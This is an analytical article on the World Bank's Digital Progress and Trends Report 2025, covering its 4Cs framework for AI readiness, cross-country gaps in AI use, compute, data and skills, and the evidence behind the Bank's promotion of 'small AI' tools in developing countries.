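# The World Bank's Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025 and the Case for "Small AI"

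## The report and its four foundations of AI

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*, subtitled *Strengthening AI Foundations*, examines how far poorer countries can use artificial intelligence (AI) and what they lack to do so. It is the second report in a series on digital technology from the Bank, which lends money and gives policy advice to developing countries. Its main idea is that a country's use of AI depends on four foundations, the "4Cs": connectivity, compute, context and competency. These are, roughly, power and internet access, processing capacity, locally relevant data, and skills. The report also promotes "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do one task and run on ordinary devices.

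The report defines AI broadly to include systems that make predictions from data, recognize speech or images, and steer cars or robots. But it mostly discusses generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request.

### Authorship, date and status

Yan Liu led the World Bank team that wrote the report, under the guidance of Christine Zhenwei Qiang, the Bank's Global Director for Digital Foundations. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was the external peer reviewer, alongside nine reviewers from inside the Bank. The Bank and the Digital Development Partnership 2.0, a trust fund supported by development donors, funded the report.

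The team also consulted Meta, Microsoft and Peking University. Two of these have a commercial interest in the subject. Microsoft sells cloud computing, and Meta has released open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and modify. The report treats both rented cloud services and open models as realistic routes for poorer countries. In the acknowledgments, the team thanks the three organizations for "valuable inputs" but doesn't describe those inputs, so readers can't tell whether the consultations changed the report.

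The Bank's web pages give several dates in November 2025. One World Bank listing gives 11 November as the publication date. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), a factsheet of the main findings, is dated 21 November. The World Bank's *Building AI Foundations* (2025), a public online event, followed on 25 November, and its web page listed the report with a note that links would come soon. The formal date is probably 11 November, with the publicity coming about ten days later. The Bank also issued the overview as a separate booklet before the full book was ready.

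According to a notice at the front, the report is a product of the Bank's staff, and its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the views of the Bank, its Board of Executive Directors or the governments the directors represent. No member government has therefore signed up to its recommendations. Still, the report is closer to official policy than the notice implies. In the foreword, Axel van Trotsenburg, the Bank's Senior Managing Director, commits the World Bank Group to supporting the 4Cs and describes AI readiness as a core pillar of the Group's new digital strategy.

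### Four income groups and three kinds of AI activity

Most of the report's comparisons are between income groups. The Bank sorts economies into four classes by national income per person. The United States and Singapore are high-income economies, China and Brazil are upper-middle-income, and India and Nigeria are lower-middle-income. Rwanda is one of about 25 low-income countries. The high-income group has 17 percent of the world's people and 64 percent of its economic output.

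China and India dominate the middle-income groups. China produces 70 percent of the upper-middle-income group's scientific papers on AI, and India produces 68 percent of the lower-middle-income group's. A figure for "middle-income countries" may therefore reveal very little about Colombia or Kenya. The report partly addresses this by giving some totals that exclude China and India.

The World Bank looks at three kinds of activity within each group. *Innovation* means creating new AI technologies, models, training data or methods. For example, the African company Lelapa AI trained the language model InkubaLM from scratch in five African languages. *Adaptation* means modifying existing AI for a particular place or purpose, as the developers of SEA-LION did when they built on open models to serve Southeast Asian languages. *Adoption* means using AI without modifying it, for instance when office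 staff draft letters with Google's Gemini.

The report acknowledges that these categories overlap. Its opening chapter charts innovation and adaptation together, and an endnote explains that the count of "notable" AI models measures both. This is a weakness because the Bank most wants developing countries to focus on adaptation, and the headline numbers cannot show how much of it they are already doing.

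### Why AI needs more than power lines and schools

Economists call a technology "general-purpose" when it spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Their lesson for poor countries was to build infrastructure and educate people. Liu and Sharada Srinivasan, who wrote the opening chapter, think AI differs from these earlier technologies in two ways.

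Conventional software follows rules written by a programmer, while an AI system learns patterns from examples and can improve with new ones. AI can therefore support or replace human judgment, whereas earlier machines mostly replaced muscle or routine calculation.

The other difference is AI's dependence on data. A steam engine or a telephone network needs a great deal of equipment but no store of past examples, whereas an AI model without suitable examples works badly even where electricity is reliable. *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank's later and larger study of AI, describes several cases. An AI tool trained on data from high-income countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria because it had learned the medical practices of richer countries. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients lost much of its accuracy on data from Viet Nam, where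 the patients were different. A tool that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the lighting in their clinics did not match that in its training images.

Generative AI adds heavily to the demand for computing power. Its models improve with more data and computing power. Each answer also uses computing power, so serving another user costs more than it does with ordinary software.

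### The 4Cs

**Connectivity** covers reliable electricity, internet access and the devices people own. By this definition, a village with a mobile signal may still lack connectivity if its people cannot afford phones or have nowhere to charge them.

**Compute** is the capacity to store, process and transfer data at scale, provided by AI chips, servers, data centers and cloud services. Developers need it both to train AI models and to run them. A country's firms and agencies can rent this capacity abroad, so its government can choose between building data centers at home and securing affordable access to those in other countries.

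**Context** means training data, models and applications suited to local languages, cultures, needs and rules. It is the most loosely defined of the four foundations. The World Bank defines it only as "data" on the report's landing page, while the full text also includes fit with a country's governance. The medical tools above had power, computing and trained staff, but gave poor results because they did not suit the local context.

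**Competency** is the skill to use AI, build it into everyday work, and make new things with it. The report divides digital skills into basic, intermediate and advanced levels. A country may have many people who can use a chatbot but almost nobody who can retrain one.

All four foundations matter everywhere, but the mix a country needs depends on what it is trying to do. For adoption, the Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025 prioritizes widespread connectivity and basic digital skills. Adaptation also requires local content, better data management and specialists who can modify a model. Innovation, which at its most ambitious means developing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their time), requires high-end computing, research institutions, venture capital and world-class experts. A ministry that wants teachers to plan lessons with an existing chatbot therefore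 needs its schools to be online, but it does not need a national supercomputer.

Neither venture capital nor institutions are among the four Cs, though the report makes venture capital a condition of innovation. The framework's diagram does include a layer labeled "coordination and responsible AI governance", but the report leaves that subject mainly to a 2024 companion publication and returns to it only in a short passage on managing risks in the last chapter. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *The 5C Framework* (2026), a response from Singapore, proposes a fifth C, "concept", as the cornerstone of AI development. The World Bank's own 2026 study lists institutions and a good business environment, along with infrastructure, skills and data, among the things AI needs to be productive. It adds that organizations often adopt AI slowly even when all of these are in place. The 4Cs are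 best read as a checklist of inputs, since a country could score well on every one and still have ministries and firms that never change how they work.

### The economic forecast

Liu and Srinivasan consider AI's long-run effects almost impossible to predict. They note that some researchers expect machines to surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years, while skeptics doubt that the technology will ever repay its cost. In the short term, they expect AI's effect on productivity and living standards to be "modest", and smaller still in lower-income countries.

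This is based on the work of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who estimates that over the next decade firms in the United States can profitably automate fewer than 5 percent of all tasks and AI will raise gross domestic product (GDP) by only about 1 percent. The gain is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the saving on each. For example, if AI affects 5 percent of the economy's work and cuts the cost of that work by 20 percent, the gain is 1 percent. Poorer countries should expect less because AI mostly helps with skilled office work, of which they have little, and because many of their people lack the internet access and skills to use it.

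The estimate is only as accurate as the task share used to calculate it, which depends on what AI can do. The report says that models "can struggle with multistep problems" that call for deduction or planning, and it cites a 2024 paper on mathematics to describe the AI of the day as pattern recognition without logical reasoning. That is no longer true, and it was already doubtful in November 2025. According to a later World Bank account, AI went from well below the best human performers in competition mathematics to matching them between 2021 and 2024, and overtook human experts on doctoral-level science questions by 2024.

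The 2025 report said that "meaningful deployment and adoption" of agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, "remain rare". In August 2026 the Bank described AI that autonomously executes complex tasks as the current stage of the technology, and asked whether public services were ready for agents. The 2025 assessment is more accurate for governments in lower-income countries, which still rely overwhelmingly on predictive AI and hardly use the newer kinds.

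None of this has yet refuted the forecast of modest gains. Firms could hand over a larger share of tasks to more capable models, so Acemoglu's 1 percent now looks low as a guide to what is possible. But in its 2026 study, the Bank described definitive evidence of faster growth, or of more and better jobs, as "hard to find". It also still expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if present patterns of use persist. The Bank's publicity goes further than its evidence. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), a press release of 4 August, says developing economies could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act swiftly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

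Because the size of the gains is so uncertain, the case for the 4Cs rests partly on the argument that they are worth having anyway. In its summary of the report, the World Bank calls investment in them a "largely no-regret approach". That is easier to accept for electricity and basic skills, which a country needs whatever happens with AI, than for data centers, where a government can spend a great deal on equipment that soon becomes outdated.

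### Premature de-professionalization

The report's gravest economic warning is that generative AI may limit how many skilled service jobs developing countries create in the future. Countries have usually grown rich by moving workers from farms into factories and then into offices. In recent decades automation has cut that path short for many of them, with factory employment peaking earlier, at a lower share of the workforce and at lower incomes than in the first industrial countries. Economists call this premature deindustrialization. In a 2024 working paper, Liu argued that generative AI may do the same to skilled services such as accounting, programming and finance, and the World Bank has adopted her term for this, "premature deprofessionalization".

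Whether it happens depends on which grows faster, productivity or demand. Suppose AI doubles what each accountant can do while demand for accounting grows by half. A country that employed 100 accountants then needs 75. If demand triples instead, it needs 150. The World Bank team gives reasons for both hope and fear. AI could help workers in poorer countries match the performance of those in rich ones and so win more outsourced work. The economist David Autor thinks it could also let people with mid-level skills make decisions now reserved for experts. But firms in rich countries could use AI to do the outsourced work themselves.

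Early evidence on AI's effect on jobs is mixed. The World Bank reported in 2026 that generative AI had reduced monthly job postings in India for the white-collar occupations most open to automation, and that entry-level workers bore a disproportionate share of the loss. Studies of China found a similar pattern among highly educated entry-level workers. Across developing countries, however, employment has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

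The Bank also estimates that generative AI could automate 4.5 percent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones. The share is lower in poorer countries largely because they have so few professional jobs, so the estimate does not address Liu's concern that they may never gain more of them.

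## What the report measures: gaps in use, compute, data and skills

In April 2025, 24 percent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The rate was 5.8 percent for the upper-middle-income group and 4.7 percent for the lower-middle-income group, while in low-income countries it was only 0.7 percent. These World Bank figures come from web traffic data.

### How web traffic becomes a usage rate

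*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025) tracks visits to the 60 most popular generative-AI tools with data from Semrush, a web analytics company. Hundreds of data providers supply Semrush with "clickstream" records, anonymous logs of the pages a sample of people open. Semrush uses this sample to estimate how many people visit a site, where they live, and their age and sex. The usage rate is a country's estimated visitors divided by its number of internet users.

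Website visits don't include use of the ChatGPT phone app. This omission probably matters most in low-income countries, where there is less than one fixed broadband subscription per 100 people and most users go online by phone. The figures also cover only one tool. ChatGPT received nearly 80 percent of the traffic to the 60 tools, but Liu and colleagues found that several Chinese tools get more than 90 percent of their visits from inside China. Since China is the largest upper-middle-income country, the 5.8 percent figure understates that group's use of generative AI.

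A rate among internet users also ignores everyone who is offline. Multiplying it by the share of people online gives a rough rate for the whole population:

| Income group | ChatGPT users, % of internet users (April 2025) | Internet users, % of population (2024) | ChatGPT users, % of population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 24 | 93.4 | 22.4 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8 | 80.7 | 4.7 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7 | 54.0 | 2.5 |
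| Low | 0.7 | 26.5 | 0.19 |

The gap in use between high- and low-income countries is about 34-fold among internet users and about 120-fold among whole populations, though rounding could put the second ratio between about 110 and 133. Internet access accounts for only a 3.5-fold difference, so on these figures, connecting everyone in low-income countries would help but leave most of the gap in place.

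The estimates are at least roughly consistent with each other. About 1.4 billion people live in high-income countries, and 22.4 percent of them is roughly 310 million users, or a little over 60 percent of the 500 million monthly ChatGPT users the World Bank reports worldwide. The remainder, a little under 40 percent, is close to the "over 40 percent" of traffic that the Bank attributes to middle-income countries.

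The World Bank's summary of the report cites the 40 percent figure as a sign that AI is "gaining momentum" in developing countries. Yet middle-income countries supplied more than half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch in November 2022. Their use has grown since then, though more slowly than in rich countries.

### Firms and their employees

Companies have been much slower than individuals to adopt AI. Surveys by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, found that only 8 percent of firms used it on average. The World Bank dates this figure to 2023 in its text and 2024 in its chart. National rates ranged from 2 percent in Romania to 28 percent in South Korea. Brazil, at 13 percent, was well above the average, so firm adoption does not simply follow national income.

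These surveys cover firms with at least ten employees and AI of any kind, not just chatbots. Each firm counts once, however many people it employs, which lowers the average because large firms are much more likely to adopt AI. In Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Slovenia, about half of firms with 250 or more employees use it.

A firm may also know little about how its staff use AI. In a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, 75 percent of knowledge workers said they used generative AI, and 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools to work. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a study of South Korea, found that 51.8 percent of workers had used generative AI for their jobs. That is nearly double the share of Korean firms using any AI, although the firm survey is older.

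Survey design can greatly change estimates of AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares estimates for Europe. In a 2024 survey, 12 percent of workers said they used generative AI at work. Data from the European Union's statistics office for 2025 imply that about 15 percent of working-age people did. A telephone survey that asked about "AI-powered tools" of any kind over the previous 12 months found 30 percent.

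Samples recruited online can give far higher figures. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), 91 percent of South African respondents used some form of AI, compared with 74 percent in the United States. The researchers ran the survey only online, did not weight the answers, and warned that the sample did not represent the public-sector workforce. Microsoft estimated that 23.1 percent of South Africa's working-age population used generative AI, the South African news site IT-Online reported in 2026.

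### AI use since the report

Microsoft has published the most comparable figures since the World Bank's report. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative-AI product, based on telemetry, the usage records that its software sends to Microsoft. It adjusts for differences between countries in operating systems, devices and internet access. *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) covers 2025, and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* adds the first quarter of 2026. "Global North" and "Global South" roughly mean the richer and the developing countries.

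| Period | Global North, % | Global South, % | Gap, percentage points | North divided by South |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and it is widening in percentage points. But the ratio between the two groups has hardly changed, because use has grown at a similar rate in both. The last period is shorter than the others, so it is not perfectly comparable with them.

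Microsoft's and the World Bank's estimates of generative-AI use are close for rich countries but far apart for the rest. For early 2025, the Bank's web-traffic method gives 22.4 percent of people in high-income countries, close to Microsoft's 22.9 percent for the Global North. But it gives only 2.5 to 4.7 percent for middle-income countries, while Microsoft has 13.1 percent for the Global South. Part of the difference arises because Microsoft counts every generative-AI product and leaves out children and the elderly. The web-traffic method probably also misses much of the use on phones and on tools other than ChatGPT.

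Microsoft's paper on its method, *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), also reports limited data for Russia, Iran and parts of China. In addition, a single average for the Global South hides how low use is in the poorest countries, where the World Bank found the lowest use. It is therefore safer to say that low-income countries are far behind than to quote "120-fold" as a measured fact.

AI use in the United Arab Emirates rose from 64 percent at the end of 2025 to 70.1 percent in early 2026. The United States ranked only 21st, at 31.3 percent. South Korea, Thailand and Japan made the largest gains, which Microsoft attributes partly to AI's improved performance in Asian languages.

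### Who builds AI

By the World Bank's count, high-income countries produced 87 percent of "notable" AI models. They also have 86 percent of AI start-ups, which have raised 91 percent of AI venture capital. Low- and middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 percent of the world's people but less than 1 percent of the models and the funding.

The model count comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of more than 900 notable models going back to the 1950s. The World Bank credits each model to the country of its leading contributor. The United States has 62 percent of the models and China 13 percent, while India has two models and Argentina one. Because the total covers seven decades, it is a poor guide to who is building models now, and it includes a long period when the United States had few rivals. China, however, filed 66 percent of the world's generative-AI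 patent applications between 2014 and 2023.

The start-up figures come from CB Insights, a company that tracks venture-backed businesses. Its database is likely to miss small firms that never seek such funding, and the World Bank acknowledges that data on start-ups in poorer countries are limited. The report gives India's share of the roughly 21,000 AI start-ups worldwide as "4 percent (27 start-ups)", but 4 percent would be about 850. The percentage is almost certainly the correct figure, because high-income countries have 86 percent, China 6 percent and the remaining developing countries 4 percent, which leaves 4 percent for India.

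### Computing power

No public source records how many AI chips each country has or can rent. Companies treat the information as a trade secret, and some governments as a matter of national security. The World Bank therefore uses four substitute measures and calls the results "just indicative".

**Supercomputers.** High-income countries host 86 percent of the machines on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers and 97 percent of their combined capacity. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and the ranking test reflects scientific computing more than AI. Technology companies own millions of AI chips, mostly in data centers that are not on the list.

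The United States has 50 percent of the world's secure internet servers, other high-income countries have 41 percent, and the rest of the world has 9 percent. Per person, the United States has 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. The World Bank presents this indicator under the label "AI chips and servers", but it counts the encryption certificates that websites use to protect their visitors' data, so a small online shop can add to the total without owning any AI chips.

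**Co-location data centers** rent space and power to many customers, who run their own servers there. High-income countries have 77 percent of the world's co-location capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. These figures, from the research company TeleGeography, measure capacity in megawatts of power, so they don't distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers. They also exclude data centers that companies such as Google and Microsoft build for themselves.

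The United States supplies 87 percent of the world's exports of cloud computing, which lets customers rent processing power over the internet. The World Bank dates this share to 2023 in its main messages but to 2016–21 in the chapter on compute, where it cites a study based on company accounts. Other trade statistics put American cloud exports at $8.3 billion in 2023, with 84 percent going to high-income countries and none to low-income ones. That total equals 4 percent of the revenue of the three largest American cloud companies. Much of their foreign business passes through local subsidiaries, and the statistics omit trade with a country if it falls below a certain value, so low-income countries may well be buying some cloud services that the data do not capture.

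China's share of the world's computing power varies widely with the measure used. It has 1 percent of secure servers, 2 percent of TOP500 capacity and 7 percent of co-location capacity, but it provided 13 percent of the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in the company's 2024/25 financial year. The number of secure servers is therefore a poor guide to any country's AI capacity. Low-income countries have a share near zero on all four measures, so they clearly lack computing power, although the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

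Cloud exports come closest to measuring access, because they include chips rented from abroad. The other three show only where the equipment is.

### Internet access and cost

Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people online rose from 91.1 to 93.4 percent in high-income countries, from 48.8 to 54.0 percent in lower-middle-income countries and from 23.1 to 26.5 percent in low-income countries. The gap between the richest and poorest groups narrowed slightly, from 68 to 67 percentage points. About 2.6 billion people were still offline in 2024, 1.8 billion of them in rural areas. Only about 170 million people lived without mobile network coverage, so most offline people had coverage but did not use it.

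Price is one reason. In low-income countries, a basic fixed broadband plan with 5 gigabytes of data cost 29 percent of average monthly income in 2024. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, considers broadband affordable at 2 percent of income or less. But hardly anyone in these countries buys fixed broadband. Mobile broadband costs about a fifth as much, which suggests roughly 6 percent of income, still three times the affordability threshold.

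The chapter's headline message is that gaps in affordability have widened, but the figures beneath it suggest the opposite. Between 2022 and 2023, fixed broadband prices in low-income countries fell by 18 percent and mobile prices by 8 percent. The evidence of a widening gap is much stronger for speed. Typical fixed connections in high-income countries became more than 50 percent faster between 2023 and 2024, while speeds in the two poorest country groups stayed below 25 megabits per second.

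Data traffic has diverged as well. In 2023 it reached about 1,400 gigabytes per person in high-income countries, 400 in upper-middle-income countries, 100 in lower-middle-income countries and 5 in low-income countries. But the 280-fold gap between high-income and low-income countries is a poor measure of readiness for AI, because video uses far more data than text, and someone could exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot on a few gigabytes.

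The World Bank includes electricity and devices in its definition of connectivity, but its connectivity chapter has no figures on how many people have reliable power or own a smartphone. The chapter has several pages on exports of electronics and digital services, which have less to do with whether a clinic or school can use AI.

### Language and training data

About 19 percent of the world's people speak English, yet 45 percent of web pages in a large public archive are in English, as are 56 percent of the open datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Video is more varied, with English accounting for only 21 percent of YouTube videos and Hindi for 7.6 percent, which matches Hindi's share of the world's speakers.

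A count of datasets does not account for their size. It also does not show how well a model works in Hausa or Lao, because models can apply some of what they learn in one language to another. Test scores for each language would be more informative. Microsoft's first *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. This supports the World Bank's view that context matters separately from connectivity, though other differences between countries could explain part of the result.

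The investment figures are less reliable. According to the World Bank, investors put $32 billion of venture capital into AI training data, with 56 percent going to the United States, 17 percent to China and 3 percent to India. The report's text gives the period as 2012–23, but its chart shows 2014–23. To count start-ups in the field, the researchers searched company descriptions for "data management", "data collection" or "data tracking". That search would also pick up many software firms that have nothing to do with training AI.

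### Skills, job vacancies and migration

Two-thirds of people in high-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 38 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 21 percent in lower-middle-income countries and less than 5 percent in low-income countries. About 10 percent of people in the richest group have advanced skills such as programming, compared with less than 1 percent in the poorest. These figures cover 49 high-income countries but only 5 of about 25 low-income ones, so a few unusual countries could shift the low-income average a great deal.

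The World Bank measured demand for skills using online job advertisements collected by Lightcast, a labor-market data company. Between 2021 and 2024, vacancies requiring AI skills other than generative AI grew by 16 percent in upper-middle-income countries, 11 percent in lower-middle-income countries and 2 percent in high-income countries. In the foreword, van Trotsenburg presents this as a sign of opportunity.

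AI vacancies in upper-middle-income countries grew 16 percent over three years, but this added only about 31,000, for a total of 225,000. High-income countries still had more than 70 percent of AI vacancies in 2024. Lightcast searches mainly in English and other European languages, so it misses most Chinese vacancies, and online advertisements overrepresent office jobs in large cities. The World Bank thinks better data coverage explains some of the early rise in demand for advanced digital skills in developing countries, and it may also explain some of the apparent growth in AI jobs.

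Vacancies that ask for generative-AI skills rose ninefold, but the World Bank is inconsistent about when the rise began. The report's main messages give 2022, while its skills chapter and the World Bank's online summary give 2021. The other figures in the chapter fit 2022 better. The United States had 84,000 such vacancies in 2024, or 30 percent of the total, which implies about 280,000 worldwide and about 31,000 before a ninefold rise. But in 2021 the United States had only 3,000 and all middle-income countries together had about 5,000, so the other rich countries would have needed about 23,000, nearly eight times the American number, for 2021 to be right. Vacancies asking for these skills made up only 0.2 percent of all online vacancies in 2024.

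Many skilled workers leave the countries that train them. In 2022, three to four times as many highly skilled people left Bangladesh, Lebanon, Nigeria and Ukraine as moved there, according to LinkedIn. The World Bank calls them "digital talent" in its key messages, but its chart covers highly skilled workers of every kind. Ukraine was also at war that year. The ratio does not measure the share of a country's skilled workers who left, because a country that attracts almost no foreigners can have a high ratio even if few of its own people leave.

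In 2022, 7 percent of elite AI researchers came from India, but almost none worked there. The United States produced 28 percent and employed 57 percent.

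## Small AI: what it is, how it works and how good the evidence is

The World Bank presents small AI as something poorer countries can use now, while they still lack computing power, internet access and skills. In the main messages of its 2025 report, the Bank defines small AI as "affordable, accessible, and designed for everyday devices", and adds that it is "potentially limited in scale". In the overview, the Bank calls small AI "less accurate and scalable" than "big AI", its name for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

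Small AI features more in the Bank's publicity than in the report's analysis. The foreword, main messages and overview all promote it, but the term doesn't appear in any chapter or section title in the full book's table of contents. The overview takes its definition from *Small AI, big impact*, a 2025 World Bank blog post by Sangbu Kim, the Bank's vice president for digital, and Christine Zhenwei Qiang, who also co-wrote the overview. The post lists five traits: a small AI tool serves a particular field or place, needs only small specialized datasets, works offline on ordinary devices, adapts an existing model, and costs little to run.

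### Three meanings of "small"

Many of the Bank's examples lack some of these traits, because the Bank uses "small" to describe the size of the model, the breadth of the task and the user's handheld device.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that store what it has learned. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes of memory. The World Bank estimates in its 2026 study that models up to this size can run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. Models with 10 to 100 billion parameters need a server, which can be in the same building as its users, and larger ones need a data center and constant internet access. Some models in the smallest class are still far too big for a cheap phone, which may have only a few gigabytes of memory.

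A tool can also be small because it does one job, such as recognizing crop diseases. Image classifiers designed for phones often have only a few million parameters, so they fit easily on old devices. A specialized model can also outperform a much larger one on a narrow task. The World Bank cites one that did so at flagging hate speech on Nigerian Twitter.

But the Bank also counts tools that are small only at the user's end. Rori, a mathematics tutor used in Ghana, and Ask Viamo Anything, which answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, both rely on large models in the cloud. The World Bank says in its factsheet that small AI works "without needing major underlying digital infrastructure". That is true of a crop-disease app that runs on the phone, but Rori needs a data center and a working network, although the school does not have to own either.

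According to the World Bank's 2026 study, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. Output of that quality cost about $20 in 2022 and only a few cents two years later. Small models have therefore become much more useful, but large ones are now so cheap to rent that cost alone is a weaker reason for a government to avoid them. The better reasons to run a model locally are that it works without a signal and that the data can stay in the country.

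### How a phone diagnoses a diseased leaf

The Bank's favorite example is a farmer who photographs a sick plant to get a diagnosis. To build a tool that does this, developers collect pictures of healthy and diseased leaves, and specialists label them. A computer then adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. This training takes much more computing than a single diagnosis, but developers can do it on rented machines and then install the model on thousands of phones.

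When the farmer takes a photograph, the app converts it into a grid of numbers. The model performs a long series of calculations on them and produces a score for each condition it was trained to recognize, perhaps 0.85 for a virus, 0.10 for mite damage and 0.05 for a healthy leaf. The app picks the highest score, or prompts the farmer to take another picture if none is high enough. It finds the stored advice for that condition and displays it or reads it aloud in the farmer's language. Nuru, an app used in Kenya, makes its diagnosis on the phone, offline. Other tools send the picture to a server, which allows a bigger model but requires a signal.

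The tool depends on all of the 4Cs. Connectivity provides a charged phone and an occasional link for updates. Compute is needed mainly for training, though an old phone may be too slow or have too poor a camera. Context supplies pictures of local crops and diseases. It is probably the most likely source of hidden errors, because a simple classifier can choose only among the diseases it was trained on and may mislabel a new disease as one of those. Competency includes the farmer's ability to take a clear picture and the developers' ability to notice when the model has stopped working well.

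A correct diagnosis helps little if the farmer cannot get the treatment. Ajay Banga, the Bank's president, describes a woman in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh who cannot read the name of the disease or the insecticide. She points an old phone at a leaf and presses a button, and her cooperative delivers what she needs. Much of the benefit here comes from the cooperative, which none of the 4Cs covers.

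### The case Banga and Donohoe make

In October 2025, a month before the report came out, Banga said he was "not certain" that developing countries could use AI to skip stages of development (Harris, 2025, *World Bank Chief 'Not Certain' Developing Nations Can Leapfrog With AI*). The report then said that small AI "enables developing countries to leapfrog traditional barriers".

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he sounded more confident. He told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that large models need computing power, electricity, data and skilled people, and that very few countries outside the developed world have all four, "other than maybe India and China". He warned that if the discussion stayed fixed on such models, "we will lose the hearts and minds of emerging markets". He called small AI a "productivity enhancer with no negative job consequences, only positive".

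He developed the argument at a technology summit in Singapore on 21 May 2026. In the World Bank's transcript of the talk, *The 1.2 Billion Jobs Challenge*, he says that 1.2 billion young people in emerging markets will reach working age over 15 years, while economists expect only 400 million new jobs. He presented small AI as a way to make farmers, clinics and small firms more productive. In his example from Indonesia, a nurse photographs a rash and sends the picture to a doctor who serves ten clinics. The doctor runs the picture through a simple app and either recommends an ointment or refers the patient to a hospital.

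Banga's four requirements apply mainly to countries that want to build or host large models. Using a large model takes much less, as Rori and Ask Viamo Anything show. Banga counters that renting models from companies in a handful of countries works only while data can cross borders freely, and he expects governments to start treating data as a matter of national security. That is a reasonable case for keeping some capacity at home, but it concerns control over data rather than what poor countries can afford. Small AI doesn't remove the dependence on foreign companies either, since Google built the platform in his Uttar Pradesh example.

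It is also unclear who makes the diagnosis in that example. At Davos, Banga described a tool that runs on phones with local computing. But Daily Excelsior's *World Bank chief backs 'Small AI' for farmers, rural communities* (2026), a report on the Singapore talk, says that agricultural experts in the region send the diagnosis and advice. If experts review each picture, the tool is safer, but its use cannot grow much faster than the supply of experts.

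The broadest claim came from Paschal Donohoe, the Bank's chief knowledge officer, during its October 2026 Annual Meetings in Bangkok. He said that growth which might have taken centuries could now happen "within decades", according to Stan (2026), in *World Bank backs 'small AI' for developing countries*, which summarizes a Guardian article. His example was Indian farmers who need soil analysis in their own language. He said there would never be enough scientists to provide it for every small farm. That shortage is a good reason to try such tools, but it is not evidence that they can speed up a whole economy, and the evaluations so far measure outcomes on a much smaller scale.

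### What the evaluations measured

The World Bank's 2026 study gives results for four tools that it classes as small AI:

| Tool | Where the model runs | Type of evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rori (mathematics, Ghana) | Large model in the cloud | Randomized trial | About one extra year of learning |
| PROMPTS (maternal health, Kenya) | Small model on its own server | Randomized trial in 40 health facilities | Mothers knew more and sought care more often |
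| Cough Against TB (tuberculosis, India) | Small model on the phone | Test of accuracy | Flagged 9 in 10 people who had the disease |
| Nuru (crop disease) | Small model on the phone | Comparison with agricultural advisers | More accurate than the advisers |

Both randomized trials tested tools that run on servers. For the two tools that run entirely on a phone, the Bank reports only accuracy. The evidence on whether people end up healthier or better off is therefore weakest for the offline tools that best fit the Bank's definition of small AI.

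**Education.** Students in the Ghanaian trial used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week over eight months, or roughly 35 hours in all. A year's learning is a large gain for so little time. The World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026), a public question session, put usage at an hour a day, seven times as much. The weekly figure is more reliable because it comes from a 2026 study that cites the trial directly.

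The trial tested scripted lessons, regular practice and a large language model as a package, so the result does not show how much the model added or whether a small model would do as well. The widely quoted $5 per student is the running cost, which presumably leaves out much of the expense of developing the lessons. The Bank supported Rori's deployment, so it is not a neutral observer.

The sources also differ on how Rori is delivered. The 2026 study describes it as working by text message on basic phones, while the 2025 report calls it a WhatsApp tutor. The difference affects which schools could use it, because WhatsApp needs an internet connection and does not run on the simplest phones.

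**Health.** The tuberculosis figure comes from the website of Wadhwani AI, which developed the app with India's Central Tuberculosis Division. The figure is the app's sensitivity, the share of people with tuberculosis that it detects. A screening tool must also avoid flagging too many healthy people, and the World Bank gives no figure for that. Suppose 1,000 people cough into the phone and 20 have tuberculosis. The app would find 18 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 10 percent of the healthy people, clinics would run 98 unnecessary tests, and at 30 percent they would run 294. Running 98 extra tests might be well worth it to find 18 cases, but 294 might overwhelm a rural laboratory.

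*Small AI, big bets*, a later World Bank blog post by Kim and Jonathan Nagao, adds that the app has screened more than 120,000 people and raised correct diagnoses "by up to 16 percent". That figure is the best result, and the post doesn't give the average or explain the comparison.

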